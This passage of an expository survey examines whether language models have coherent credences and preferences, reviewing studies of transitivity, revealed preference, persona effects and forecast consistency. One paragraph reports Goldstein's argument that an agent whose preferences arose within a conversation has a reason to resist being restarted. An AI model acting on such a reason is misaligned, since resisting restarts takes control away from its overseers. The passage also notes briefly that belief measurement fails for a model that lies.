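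The definition allows credences to be incoherent, as it must if a test is to find violations. Suppose the tester asks whether it is the case that the bridge did not open before 1900, and the model gives assent a probability of 0.21 and dissent 0.49. Its credence in "not p" is then 0.21/0.70, or 0.30. Together with its credence of 0.80 in p, this adds up to 1.10, so the model is open to a Dutch book. But the measurement may be at fault. In ordinary English, "no" in reply to a negative question can mean "no, it didn't", and a model that has learned this usage will look incoherent when its answers are only ambiguous.

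The formula also leaves out hedged answers. Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure that" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. But if a model answers "probably" with a probability of 0.70, "yes" with 0.28 and "no" with 0.02, its credence comes out as 0.28/0.30, or about 0.93, although it hedges most of the time. Hofweber and colleagues also concede that the method measures only the belief a model reveals, and fails for a model that can lie. And if a model writes out its reasoning first, its next token is the start of the reasoning, so the tester has to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of longer texts.

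Other methods can give different results. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods: asking the model how confident it is, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the output probabilities. A model might report 90% confidence in the bridge's date, answer "yes" in 14 runs out of 20, and have a credence of 0.80 by the formula. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but warn that researchers' claims about those credences may still be generally false, because the methods may all fail to track them.

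### Predicting sentences and predicting events

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a model's answers will be incoherent even if its token probabilities are perfectly coherent. He assumes that answers with the same meaning get the same probability. For example, "yes" in answer to "Is A true?" must be as probable as "no" in answer to "Is A not true?".

Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model spreads its probability over three forecasts:

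| Forecast | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent, but the model's answers are not if it is asked about A, B, and "A or B" separately and always gives the likeliest answer. It answers 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it answers 30%, because two of the forecasts give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6, so its answers make "A or B" less likely than B alone.

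A person who was unsure which forecast to trust would average them. For A this gives

0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21%,

and the same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two. The likeliest sentence about an event can therefore differ from the best estimate of how likely the event is. If the model draws its answers at random instead, Goldstein points out, it becomes even less consistent, because it will sometimes contradict itself on the same question.

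### The proof for preferences

The same trouble can affect choices. Let the model spread its probability over four rankings of A, B and C:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.4 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.2 |

When someone offers A or B, the model adds up the rankings that put A first:

A over B: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

B over C: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

C over A: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

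If the model always gives the likelier answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Every ranking in the table is transitive, but the choices form a cycle, as the votes of Bales's company board did.

Goldstein claims that the architecture guarantees such cycles, provided the model spreads its probability widely enough, but the table shows only that they can occur. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, the likelier answer to every comparison would match it, so there would be no cycle. Even when no ranking has a probability above 0.5, a cycle isn't guaranteed, as a common model of noisy choice shows. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference in their utilities. The probability of choosing A over B is then 0.73, B over C 0.73, and A over C 0.88, so the likelier answers are transitive. These probabilities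 fit a spread over rankings in which even the likeliest, A ≻ B ≻ C, has a probability of just under 0.49.

Goldstein attributes the cycles to the different structures of probability and value. The probability of "train or bus" is the sum of the probabilities of the two, while its value lies between the values of the two. That is correct, but a choice probability can still be calculated from values, as in the example above. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* interprets token probabilities this way, and treats the result as a stable preference only if the model keeps to the listed options and an option's utility does not depend on whether its label is "A" or "B". Goldstein mentions this kind of noisy choice as a possible reply, but leaves it for later work.

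If the model draws its answers at random, the utilities of 2, 1 and 0 produce a cycle in about one in eight sets of three questions. A tester can recover the ranking by asking each question many times, but a trader who kept offering swaps could still profit from the variation in the answers.

### Reward training, reasoning and added software

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how a model spreads its probabilities, and Goldstein's proof depends on that spread. He regards the training as irrelevant because the trained model still produces its words from probabilities. Suppose a developer rewards a shopping model for picking whichever item a customer values more, and the customer values A above B and B above C. The model gets the most reward by always choosing A over both others and B over C. A model that has learned this even roughly has no cycle. Goldstein replies that training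 methods penalize extreme probabilities, but a probability of 0.73 was enough to avoid a cycle in the example above. However, if the raters disagree in the way the four rankings do, the training may teach the model their majority cycle.

A model that reasons before answering can calculate an estimate, for example by writing down the three forecasts, averaging them, and reporting 21% for A. It would still be predicting one token at a time, but the text before the answer would make "21%" almost certain. Goldstein accepts something similar for a long conversation, in which a model that has already said 30% for A and 40% for B can work out that it should say 70% for "A or B".

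A model may reason differently in separate runs, though. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was to be the werewolf. They then drew several probability answers from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. So a tester who starts a new run for every question may find incoherence that no single run contains.

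Added software can remove a cycle. Suppose a purchasing agent's software has a language model score three suppliers once, stores the scores 7, 5 and 4, and always buys from the highest scorer available. Its purchases can't form a cycle, because the stored scores keep the suppliers in a fixed order. If the model scored them again before each purchase, the cycle could return. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers, language agents (language models with added software for memory and planning) can have both. On one of these theories, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The purchasing agent can have such a disposition whether it comes from the model or from the stored scores.

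### How much incoherence a believer can have

Goldstein thinks that incoherent outputs may count against a model's having beliefs and desires at all. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. People make mistakes too, but we can explain these as noise or as particular biases that interfere with a general tendency to act sensibly. He argues that a language model's token probabilities better explain everything it outputs. He leaves open how much coherence a believer needs, and suggests that being as coherent as people might be enough. By that standard, language models may do fairly well on transitivity, since *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* found only a few failures across ten models.

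Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They inferred a single number from the answers to one kind of question, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

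This is good evidence against the claim that token probabilities leave nothing for beliefs to explain. To get a token probability, an observer has to run the model on the exact question, but they can use the inferred belief to predict answers to questions they haven't asked yet. Similarly, a person's beliefs would still help us predict what they do even if we had a complete account of their neurons. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

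### Which system is the agent

A tester who finds two conflicting answers must also decide whether the same agent gave both. The agent could be the weights (the numbers set in training, which every copy of the model shares), a persona, a single conversation, or the whole system with its tools and memory.

According to *the persona selection model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, training after the base-model stage refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that persona. It says we can understand an AI assistant's behaviour largely through this character's traits. The post leaves open how far models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning.

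Conflicts between personas don't require any randomness. Suppose a model answers as a cautious sailor when a question mentions boats, with credences of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.3 in dry weather. When a question mentions wheat, it answers as a hopeful farmer, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6. Each persona's credences are coherent. But if a question about rain mentions boats and a question about dry weather mentions wheat, the model's answers will be 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3.

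If each persona answered half of the runs on both questions, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the conflict would disappear, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. Repeating the question does not remove conflicts between preferences in the same way. If the four rankings in the earlier table belong to four personas, each persona's preferences are transitive, but the majority answers form a cycle no matter how many runs the tester collects.

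Andrews advises testing within a fixed role, which avoids counting such a mixture as one agent's incoherence. But the choice of role can affect the result. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their purchases substantially less consistent with any utility function. A good score in one role therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a developer should test the role that the product will have.

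Even when the role is fixed, the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most models favour equal splits when dividing money. Hiding the social setting in the prompt moved the models towards maximizing their own payoff, as did control vectors, which alter a model's internal activity directly. Asking for a particular persona had less effect. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since sharing makes less sense when the prompt mentions nobody to share with.

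Anyone who bears an agent's losses has reason to check whether its choices are coherent across roles and conversations. Suppose a company's trading agent opens a new conversation for every customer, and its prices are coherent within each conversation but differ between conversations. A customer could exploit the difference, just as an opponent could exploit a model whose probabilities depend on the language of the question. The company should therefore test the agent across conversations, and might give it a shared record of its prices.

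Which norms apply can also depend on whether we attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to a running agent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the rule of conditionalizing on new evidence doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them and because a developer who edits a model's weights changes its beliefs from outside. Their argument is reasonable for the weights, but much less convincing for a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and keeps working with that message in its context.

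Goldstein thinks the source of an agent's preferences also matters for shutdown. If the preferences belong to the weights, the agent loses little when a conversation ends, since the next one will start with the same preferences. If they developed within the conversation, the agent has a reason to resist being restarted, because its successor may have different preferences.

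## What tests of the four axioms on language models have found

Testing the four axioms requires only a model's choices, so testers can leave open whether the model has beliefs or desires. Results so far conflict. Some models rank portfolios with almost no cycles, while others change their ranking of moral wrongs when a tester swaps the order of the two options in a question. Much of the conflict comes from how testers infer preferences from answers.

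### When a split answer counts as a preference

If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.6, a tester has to decide whether it prefers A. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use three standards for choices that are noisy but may still be transitive:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking such that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
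- The *high certainty model* requires the same, but at least 90% of the time.
- The *random utility model* allows several rankings. The language model has to answer as if it drew a transitive ranking at random for each question.

They can disagree about the same answers:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
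| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

With probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5, every ranking the model draws must put A above B and B above C. Each of those rankings also puts A above C, so the model should never choose C over A, yet it does so half the time. In general, the random utility model requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

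for any three options. The probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 are those of the four personas whose majority answers formed a cycle. They pass because each persona is transitive. The row of 0.7s fails the high certainty model without any sign of intransitivity, so that standard measures how decisive a model is as well as how consistent.

A language model is unlikely to satisfy the weak utility model by chance. Seven options make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each pair (0.24%) are consistent with a ranking. But a language model whose choice probabilities are all exactly 0.5 satisfies both the weak and the random utility models without showing any preference. So does one that always names the first option, if the tester averages over both orders of each pair.

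### Afriat's test of purchases

Tests that use budgets avoid the threshold problem because the agent states quantities instead of picking a letter. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p · x. An agent that buys x₁ at prices p₁ reveals a preference for x₁ over any bundle x₂ that cost no more at those prices (p₁ · x₂ ≤ p₁ · x₁). A chain of such comparisons also reveals a preference for the first bundle over the last. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if the agent has revealed a preference for x₁ over x₂, x₁ was not cheaper than x₂ when the agent bought x₂. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if maximizing some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would produce those purchases.

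Suppose an agent has an income of 10 on two occasions:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle and kept 2 units. It has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no increasing utility function fits its choices.

Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of the violation by multiplying every budget by a factor e and counting a bundle as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. Here the other bundle costs 8 out of a budget of 10, so it becomes unaffordable once e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A money pump index instead adds up the 2 units the agent overpaid on each purchase, which gives 4 of the 20 units it spent. Andrews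 points out that Afriat's index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, if the agent could only just afford the other bundle, and that drawing prices at random avoids this.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But as Andrews notes, each task had only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. An agent that always spends half its income on each good would also score perfectly, because it never violates the axiom, whatever the goods are. The tests also provide little evidence about completeness, since the agent has to buy something, and none about continuity or substitution.

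### Gambles that tempt people into cycles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* used gambles from earlier experiments on people. One set, from the psychologist Amos Tversky, runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by 1/24. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in odds and choose the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is obvious, and if the same person chooses the better odds there, their preferences form a cycle.

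The models were six versions of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Llama 3, half base models and half post-trained for chat or instructions. They made 60,000 choices across five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the odds and prizes, and ten random seeds. The study ran 600 statistical comparisons between a transitive standard (the weak or the random utility model) and one that allowed cycles. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the random utility model. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from gambles with odds written as percentages and prizes written with a dollar sign.

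All the failures came from post-trained models. The study suggests that post-training may have made the answers more varied, but the base models may instead have passed without having any preferences between the gambles. The study combined both orders of each pair, so a base model that always chose the first gamble would have scored 0.5 everywhere and passed. The random utility model also consistently fitted the base models' answers best, as one would expect if their choice probabilities were near 0.5. Such probabilities lie well inside the range that model allows but on the border between one ranking and another. The raw choice shares would show whether the base models had preferences between the gambles.

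### Moral wrongs in two orders

Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two situations was morally worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. Each situation violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. The team prepared six blocks of situations, from severe to mild, and presented all 21 pairs in each block in both orders. They kept the two orders separate instead of averaging over them, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They queried the models between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off, and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly.

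Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied the weak utility model, 13 the random utility model and 8 the high certainty model. GPT-5.2 did best, satisfying them in 10, 5 and 6 of its 12 sets, respectively. DeepSeek satisfied the weak utility model in nine sets and the high certainty model in none, so its choices often fit a ranking, but without high certainty. Random answers would satisfy the weak utility model in about one set in 400, so 36 out of 60 is strong evidence that these choices follow some ordering.

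The rankings depend partly on the order in which the options were presented. The team compared the rankings from the two orders for each model and block, and in 26 of 30 comparisons the ranking or the violations of transitivity changed. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the options in their original order and as the second mildest with the order reversed.

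Averaging each model's 12 sets hid all this. The averages for four of the five models satisfied both the weak and the random utility models, with nearly identical rankings that put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini's average satisfied the random utility model, although Gemini had failed it in every set. Averaging can also turn transitive answers into a cycle, as in the example of the four personas.

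The unaveraged result matters more for a company whose product asks each question once, in one order, because the product will get individual choices, not the average.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reached a more favourable verdict, using investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). It tested 12 models without reasoning, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, to Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Where it could, it read the models' internal scores for the labels "A" and "B", and otherwise it relied mainly on repeated answers. Each condition has an index from 0 to 1:

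| Condition | What the model had to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with a listed label | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal chances | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Dominance | Favour higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Switch at some point between two portfolios | 1.000 | 1.000 |
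| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds when a worse third option appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Several of these tests measure less than their names suggest. The completeness index measures whether the model follows the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens, which doesn't mean that it couldn't rank the portfolios. A model with a preferential gap would score 1 if it always answered "A". A stricter definition of completeness could require the model to choose the same portfolio in both orders, but an agent with a gap could pass that too by always choosing the portfolio with the higher return.

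The bias towards a label can be strong. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity score of 0.001 corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of one of two identical portfolios. The study says this does no economic harm, since either label leads to the same portfolio. For the dominance, transitivity and continuity tests, it removed the bias by presenting each pair in both orders and halving the difference between the two resulting logarithms of the odds of answering "A".

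That correction can credit a model with a preference that its choices don't follow. Suppose a model values X above Y by 1 unit of log odds, and gives a bonus of 3 to whichever option comes first. The log odds of answering "A" are then

X first: 1 + 3 = 4, so it chooses X with probability 0.98;

Y first: −1 + 3 = 2, so it chooses Y with probability 0.88.

The model nearly always takes the first option. The corrected difference is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the test records a preference for X. Correcting for order is a reasonable way to estimate what the model values, but when an agent sees the options in only one order, the bias still affects its choice. The bias matters most when the options are close in value.

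To test continuity, the study took three portfolios that a model ranked a ≻ b ≻ c and compared b with a portfolio that moved in steps from c to a. The model passed if it preferred b at one step and the moving portfolio at another, so it had to switch at least once but could switch more often. The steps changed the return and the risk, whereas the continuity axiom concerns the probabilities in a lottery. An agent that gave return absolute priority over risk would also pass, because it would switch as soon as the moving portfolio offered a higher return than b. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out absolute priorities, and no finite number of refusals to switch could have established them.

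Independence of irrelevant alternatives also differs from the substitution axiom, although both are called "independence". It concerns how choices change when a menu gets longer. Sen's polite guest violates it by choosing a different slice when a larger one is added. The Allais choices violate substitution, but each is made from a menu of two, so they needn't violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

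Indecisive models also score better on this condition. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which means that adding a worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.920, the factor was about 1.2, but Llama hardly distinguished between portfolios to begin with. The study measures utility in percentage points of return, and one point raised the log odds by 1.48 for Gemma and by only 0.039 for Llama. Dividing the changes in log odds by these figures shows that the third portfolio shifted Gemma's comparison by the equivalent of roughly 1.8 points of return and Llama's by roughly 4, so Gemma was steadier by that measure.

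All 12 models were risk-averse, to different degrees. The study scores a portfolio with return μ and standard deviation σ as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Qwen 3 8B had a β of 0.0031 and Ministral 3 8B had a β of 0.0114. A portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation would score 4.6 with Qwen's β and 3.6 with Ministral's. One with an 8% return and a 25% standard deviation would score 5.9 with Qwen's β and 0.1 with Ministral's. Qwen would therefore choose the second portfolio and Ministral the first, so two models can both be consistent and still invest the same customer's money differently.

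### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between states of the world on a much wider range of topics, with 510 descriptions covering 30 topics from personal finances to geopolitics. According to *Incoherent Values?*, the study checked for transitivity, agreement with expected utility and consistent rates of exchange between goods. It found that a utility function could represent the models' choices and that larger, more capable models were more coherent. The paper appeared in February 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

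*Incoherent Values?* replies that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the function extends to new cases. It took some of the same descriptions and turned each into a seven-tier ladder that varies one property. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes (T1) to a person feeling happier than ever before (T7). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and people revised them. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each tier improved on the one below, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

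When the models compared tiers of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, though ladders had been kept only if another language model agreed with their order. A harder task compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death, in ten trials for each order of the options. As the tiers improve, a model should never become less likely to choose the ladder's option. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves showing how often a model chose that option met this condition. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose the greatest happiness of a person's life over saving the alligator less often than it chose the tier below.

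The 59.5% pass rate is less dire than it sounds, because a single fall anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. If each of a curve's six steps had the same independent chance of falling, that rate would correspond to a chance of about 8% per step. The study also found that, for a typical curve, a rule that never falls explained 93% of the variation. It then fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons. In 91.8% of cases, the model correctly identified which of two held-out trials had agreed with the ladder, compared with 66.4% when the tiers were shuffled. The language models clearly respond to what makes an option better, but unevenly.

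For models tested both ways, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a clear trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
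| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, which is evidence against a simple effect of size. The study suggests that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, which would make it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

The two measures in the table partly conflict. A model that chose the alligator at every tier would have a flat curve, which never falls and shows no trend. Opus 4.6 has the highest score on the main measure, the weakest trend and, on average, notably flat curves. Reasoning reduced the trend in all six models, so some of its apparent benefit may come from answers so decisive that the tier no longer affects them. A fairer score would use only curves where the model's majority choice changes, and count how many change exactly once.

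### Cycle, gap or noise

A curve that falls need not come from a cycle. Suppose the model always prefers a higher tier when it compares two tiers directly. The following curves give the probability that it chooses the ladder's option over a fixed alternative X:

| Explanation | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Preferential gap | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
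| Noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the row for a cycle, the model chooses T4 over X, X over T5, and T5 over T4. This requires the rate at which it chooses the tier over X to fall from above 0.5 for T4 to below 0.5 for T5. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 also fails the test, but the model still chooses each tier over X more often than not, so its preferences contain no cycle. A tester should also check that the rate still crosses 0.5 when the options are presented in either order and when the question is reworded.

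A preferential gap produces a plateau. The model prefers T5 to T3 but has no preference between X and either of them, so improving the ladder's option doesn't break the tie. The curve in the table passes the test, though small wobbles on the plateau would make it fail. A strong bias towards the first option produces the same plateau, because the model takes the first option in both orders at each of those tiers. To distinguish the two, a tester can read the token probabilities and correct them for position. If the corrected score rises steadily through the plateau, the model had weak preferences that the bias hid. If it doesn't rise, a gap is more likely, particularly if the model chooses "neither" when the prompt allows it.

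Noise produces small falls that move or disappear when the tester repeats the questions. If the true probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the tester draws 20 independent answers at each tier, the observed curve still falls about 32% of the time. *Incoherent Values?* used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, which should reduce this problem. It reports that most probabilities were near 0 or 1, so random sampling is unlikely to explain every fall. It also concedes that some neighbouring tiers may look alike to the models. A tester could measure cycles directly by finding the share of curves that drop from above 0.5 to below it between two tiers that the model ranks correctly.

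### The base model at the bottom of the table

GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1% on the ladders, the lowest of all 16 configurations, while the post-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5% without reasoning. The Llama study found the opposite, with failures only in post-trained models. The scoring may explain much of the difference. The ladder study scored the base model from its token probabilities, so a drop of a thousandth in its curve can count as a failure. The other models' curves are based on counts of 20 answers that are mostly alike, so they contain many exact ties, which pass. Curves that never fall also explained 96.4% of the variation in the base model's curves.

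The slides for *Incoherent Values?* go further, concluding that the result strongly supports the view of base models as mixtures of many personas. But if the mixture is fixed and every persona is transitive and ranks the tiers correctly, the share choosing the ladder's option can't fall as the tier rises, because any persona that prefers T4 to X, for example, also prefers T5 to X. The falls therefore require either incoherent personas or a mixture that changes with the wording of each tier. The second explanation is plausible, but testing it would require holding the mixture fixed, for example by assigning a role.

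### What reasoning changes

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms on several families of models and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across families and sizes. The team calls the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". That seems too strong, because the 12 models in the portfolio study had no reasoning and rarely produced cycles.

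Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model calculate. Some of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality* state a clear goal, while others leave more room for interpretation. If a prompt tells a model to make as much money as possible and offers it $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, the model can multiply to find that the gamble pays $10 on average. A model that ranks gambles by their averages satisfies transitivity because numbers have a consistent order. It satisfies substitution because replacing part of a lottery with something worth more raises the average of the whole. Its score then shows that it can follow an instruction and do arithmetic, but is little evidence of any preference of its own.

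Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models default to maximizing expected gains even without such an instruction. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. Many questions have no average payoff to calculate. Reasoning raised the share of GPT-5.4's curves that never fall, from 56% to 90% on the ladders about life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. *Incoherent Values?* suggests the difference arises because the training text contains more disagreement about religion. But the comparison rests on four ladders about life and species and only one about religion, so it needs a larger test.

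Tak and colleagues also prompted models to take on emotions. These prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, but Qwen3-4B almost entirely stopped gambling when prompted to take on fear. Refusing every gamble is consistent, so a model can comply well with the axioms in each emotional state even though its preferences change between states. A test that mixed questions from the neutral and fearful prompts would find many more violations.

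### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Reasoning | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Off | Afriat's condition on two-good budgets | Average index above 0.997 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Released by February 2025 | Not compared here | Transitivity and expected utility over states of the world | Coherence rises with scale |
| *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* | Ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 | Off | Transitivity between gambles | 11 failures in 600 comparisons |
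| Tak and colleagues | Several families, including Qwen3 | Off and on | All four axioms | Better compliance with reasoning |
| *Incoherent Values?* | 16 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Off and on | Tiers against fixed alternatives | 59.5% of curves never fall |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | 12, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Transitivity and five other conditions on portfolios | Transitivity from 0.857 to 1.000 |
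| Wasson and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | Transitivity between moral wrongs | 36 of 60 sets fit a single ranking |

The studies differ in how much has to go right before a model passes. The portfolio study scores one set of three options at a time. Wasson and colleagues require all 35 sets of three among their seven principles to be transitive. If each had a 98.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the whole group would pass with probability

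0.985³⁵ ≈ 0.59,

which is close to the 60% they found. Sets of three that share a pair are not really independent, so this is only a rough conversion. Still, a transitivity score of 0.985 on portfolios and a pass rate of 60% on moral wrongs may describe similar amounts of inconsistency.

Consistency also depends on what the choice is about. A model can rank portfolios and gambles by applying one formula to the two numbers that come with each, but it has no comparable formula for weighing ten minutes of happiness against an alligator. Developers who want to know whether an agent's choices will be consistent should therefore test it on the kind of decision it will make, in the order and format it will see.

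The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models in these studies, already have successors, and the studies used GPT-5.5 only to judge the ladders. Newer models do not necessarily do better on every measure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% on the ladders without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning.

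## What tests of beliefs, and of their fit with choices, have found

A model that ranks portfolios without a cycle may still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, or make choices that don't match its stated beliefs. Tests of the four axioms can miss both faults, because their questions usually give the odds or leave probabilities out. In other tests, researchers ask models for probabilities directly, and in a few they compare those probabilities with the models' later decisions.

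### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs concerned the weather in England, such as whether a random day in 2025 would be rainy or cold, and half concerned politics and society. The models judged the events alone and in combination. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent, for example

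P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0.

The results differed from zero in a pattern that people also show. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero on average, while sums with more added terms, like this one, were too high. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that the models pull every estimate towards 0.5. Suppose a model has coherent estimates of 0.3 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy, and 0.5 for either, but reports 0.8 times each estimate plus 0.1. Its answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third, when they should equal it. In a sum with two added and two subtracted terms, the extra 0.1s cancel. Zhu and Griffiths favour a similar theory, in which people and models moderate each judgement with a prior expectation, though they grant that a theory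 based on random noise fits the same results. On either theory, the underlying estimates can be coherent even though the reports are not. A bookmaker could still profit from the reports by selling this model the two separate tickets for 0.60 and buying back the combined one for 0.50.

### Forecasts scored by what a trader could earn

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to language models' forecasts of real events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked for each forecast separately so that the model could not adjust its answers to match. The simplest check is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability that a party wins, multiplied by the probability that it passes a bill if it wins, equals the probability that it does both.

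To score a failure, they treat the forecasts as prices in a market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p earns log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1−p)/(1−f)) if it does not. Take the agent from earlier with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The trader does best by moving rain to about 0.55 and no rain to about 0.45, and earns

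log(0.55/0.60) + log(0.55/0.50) ≈ 0.01 if it rains,

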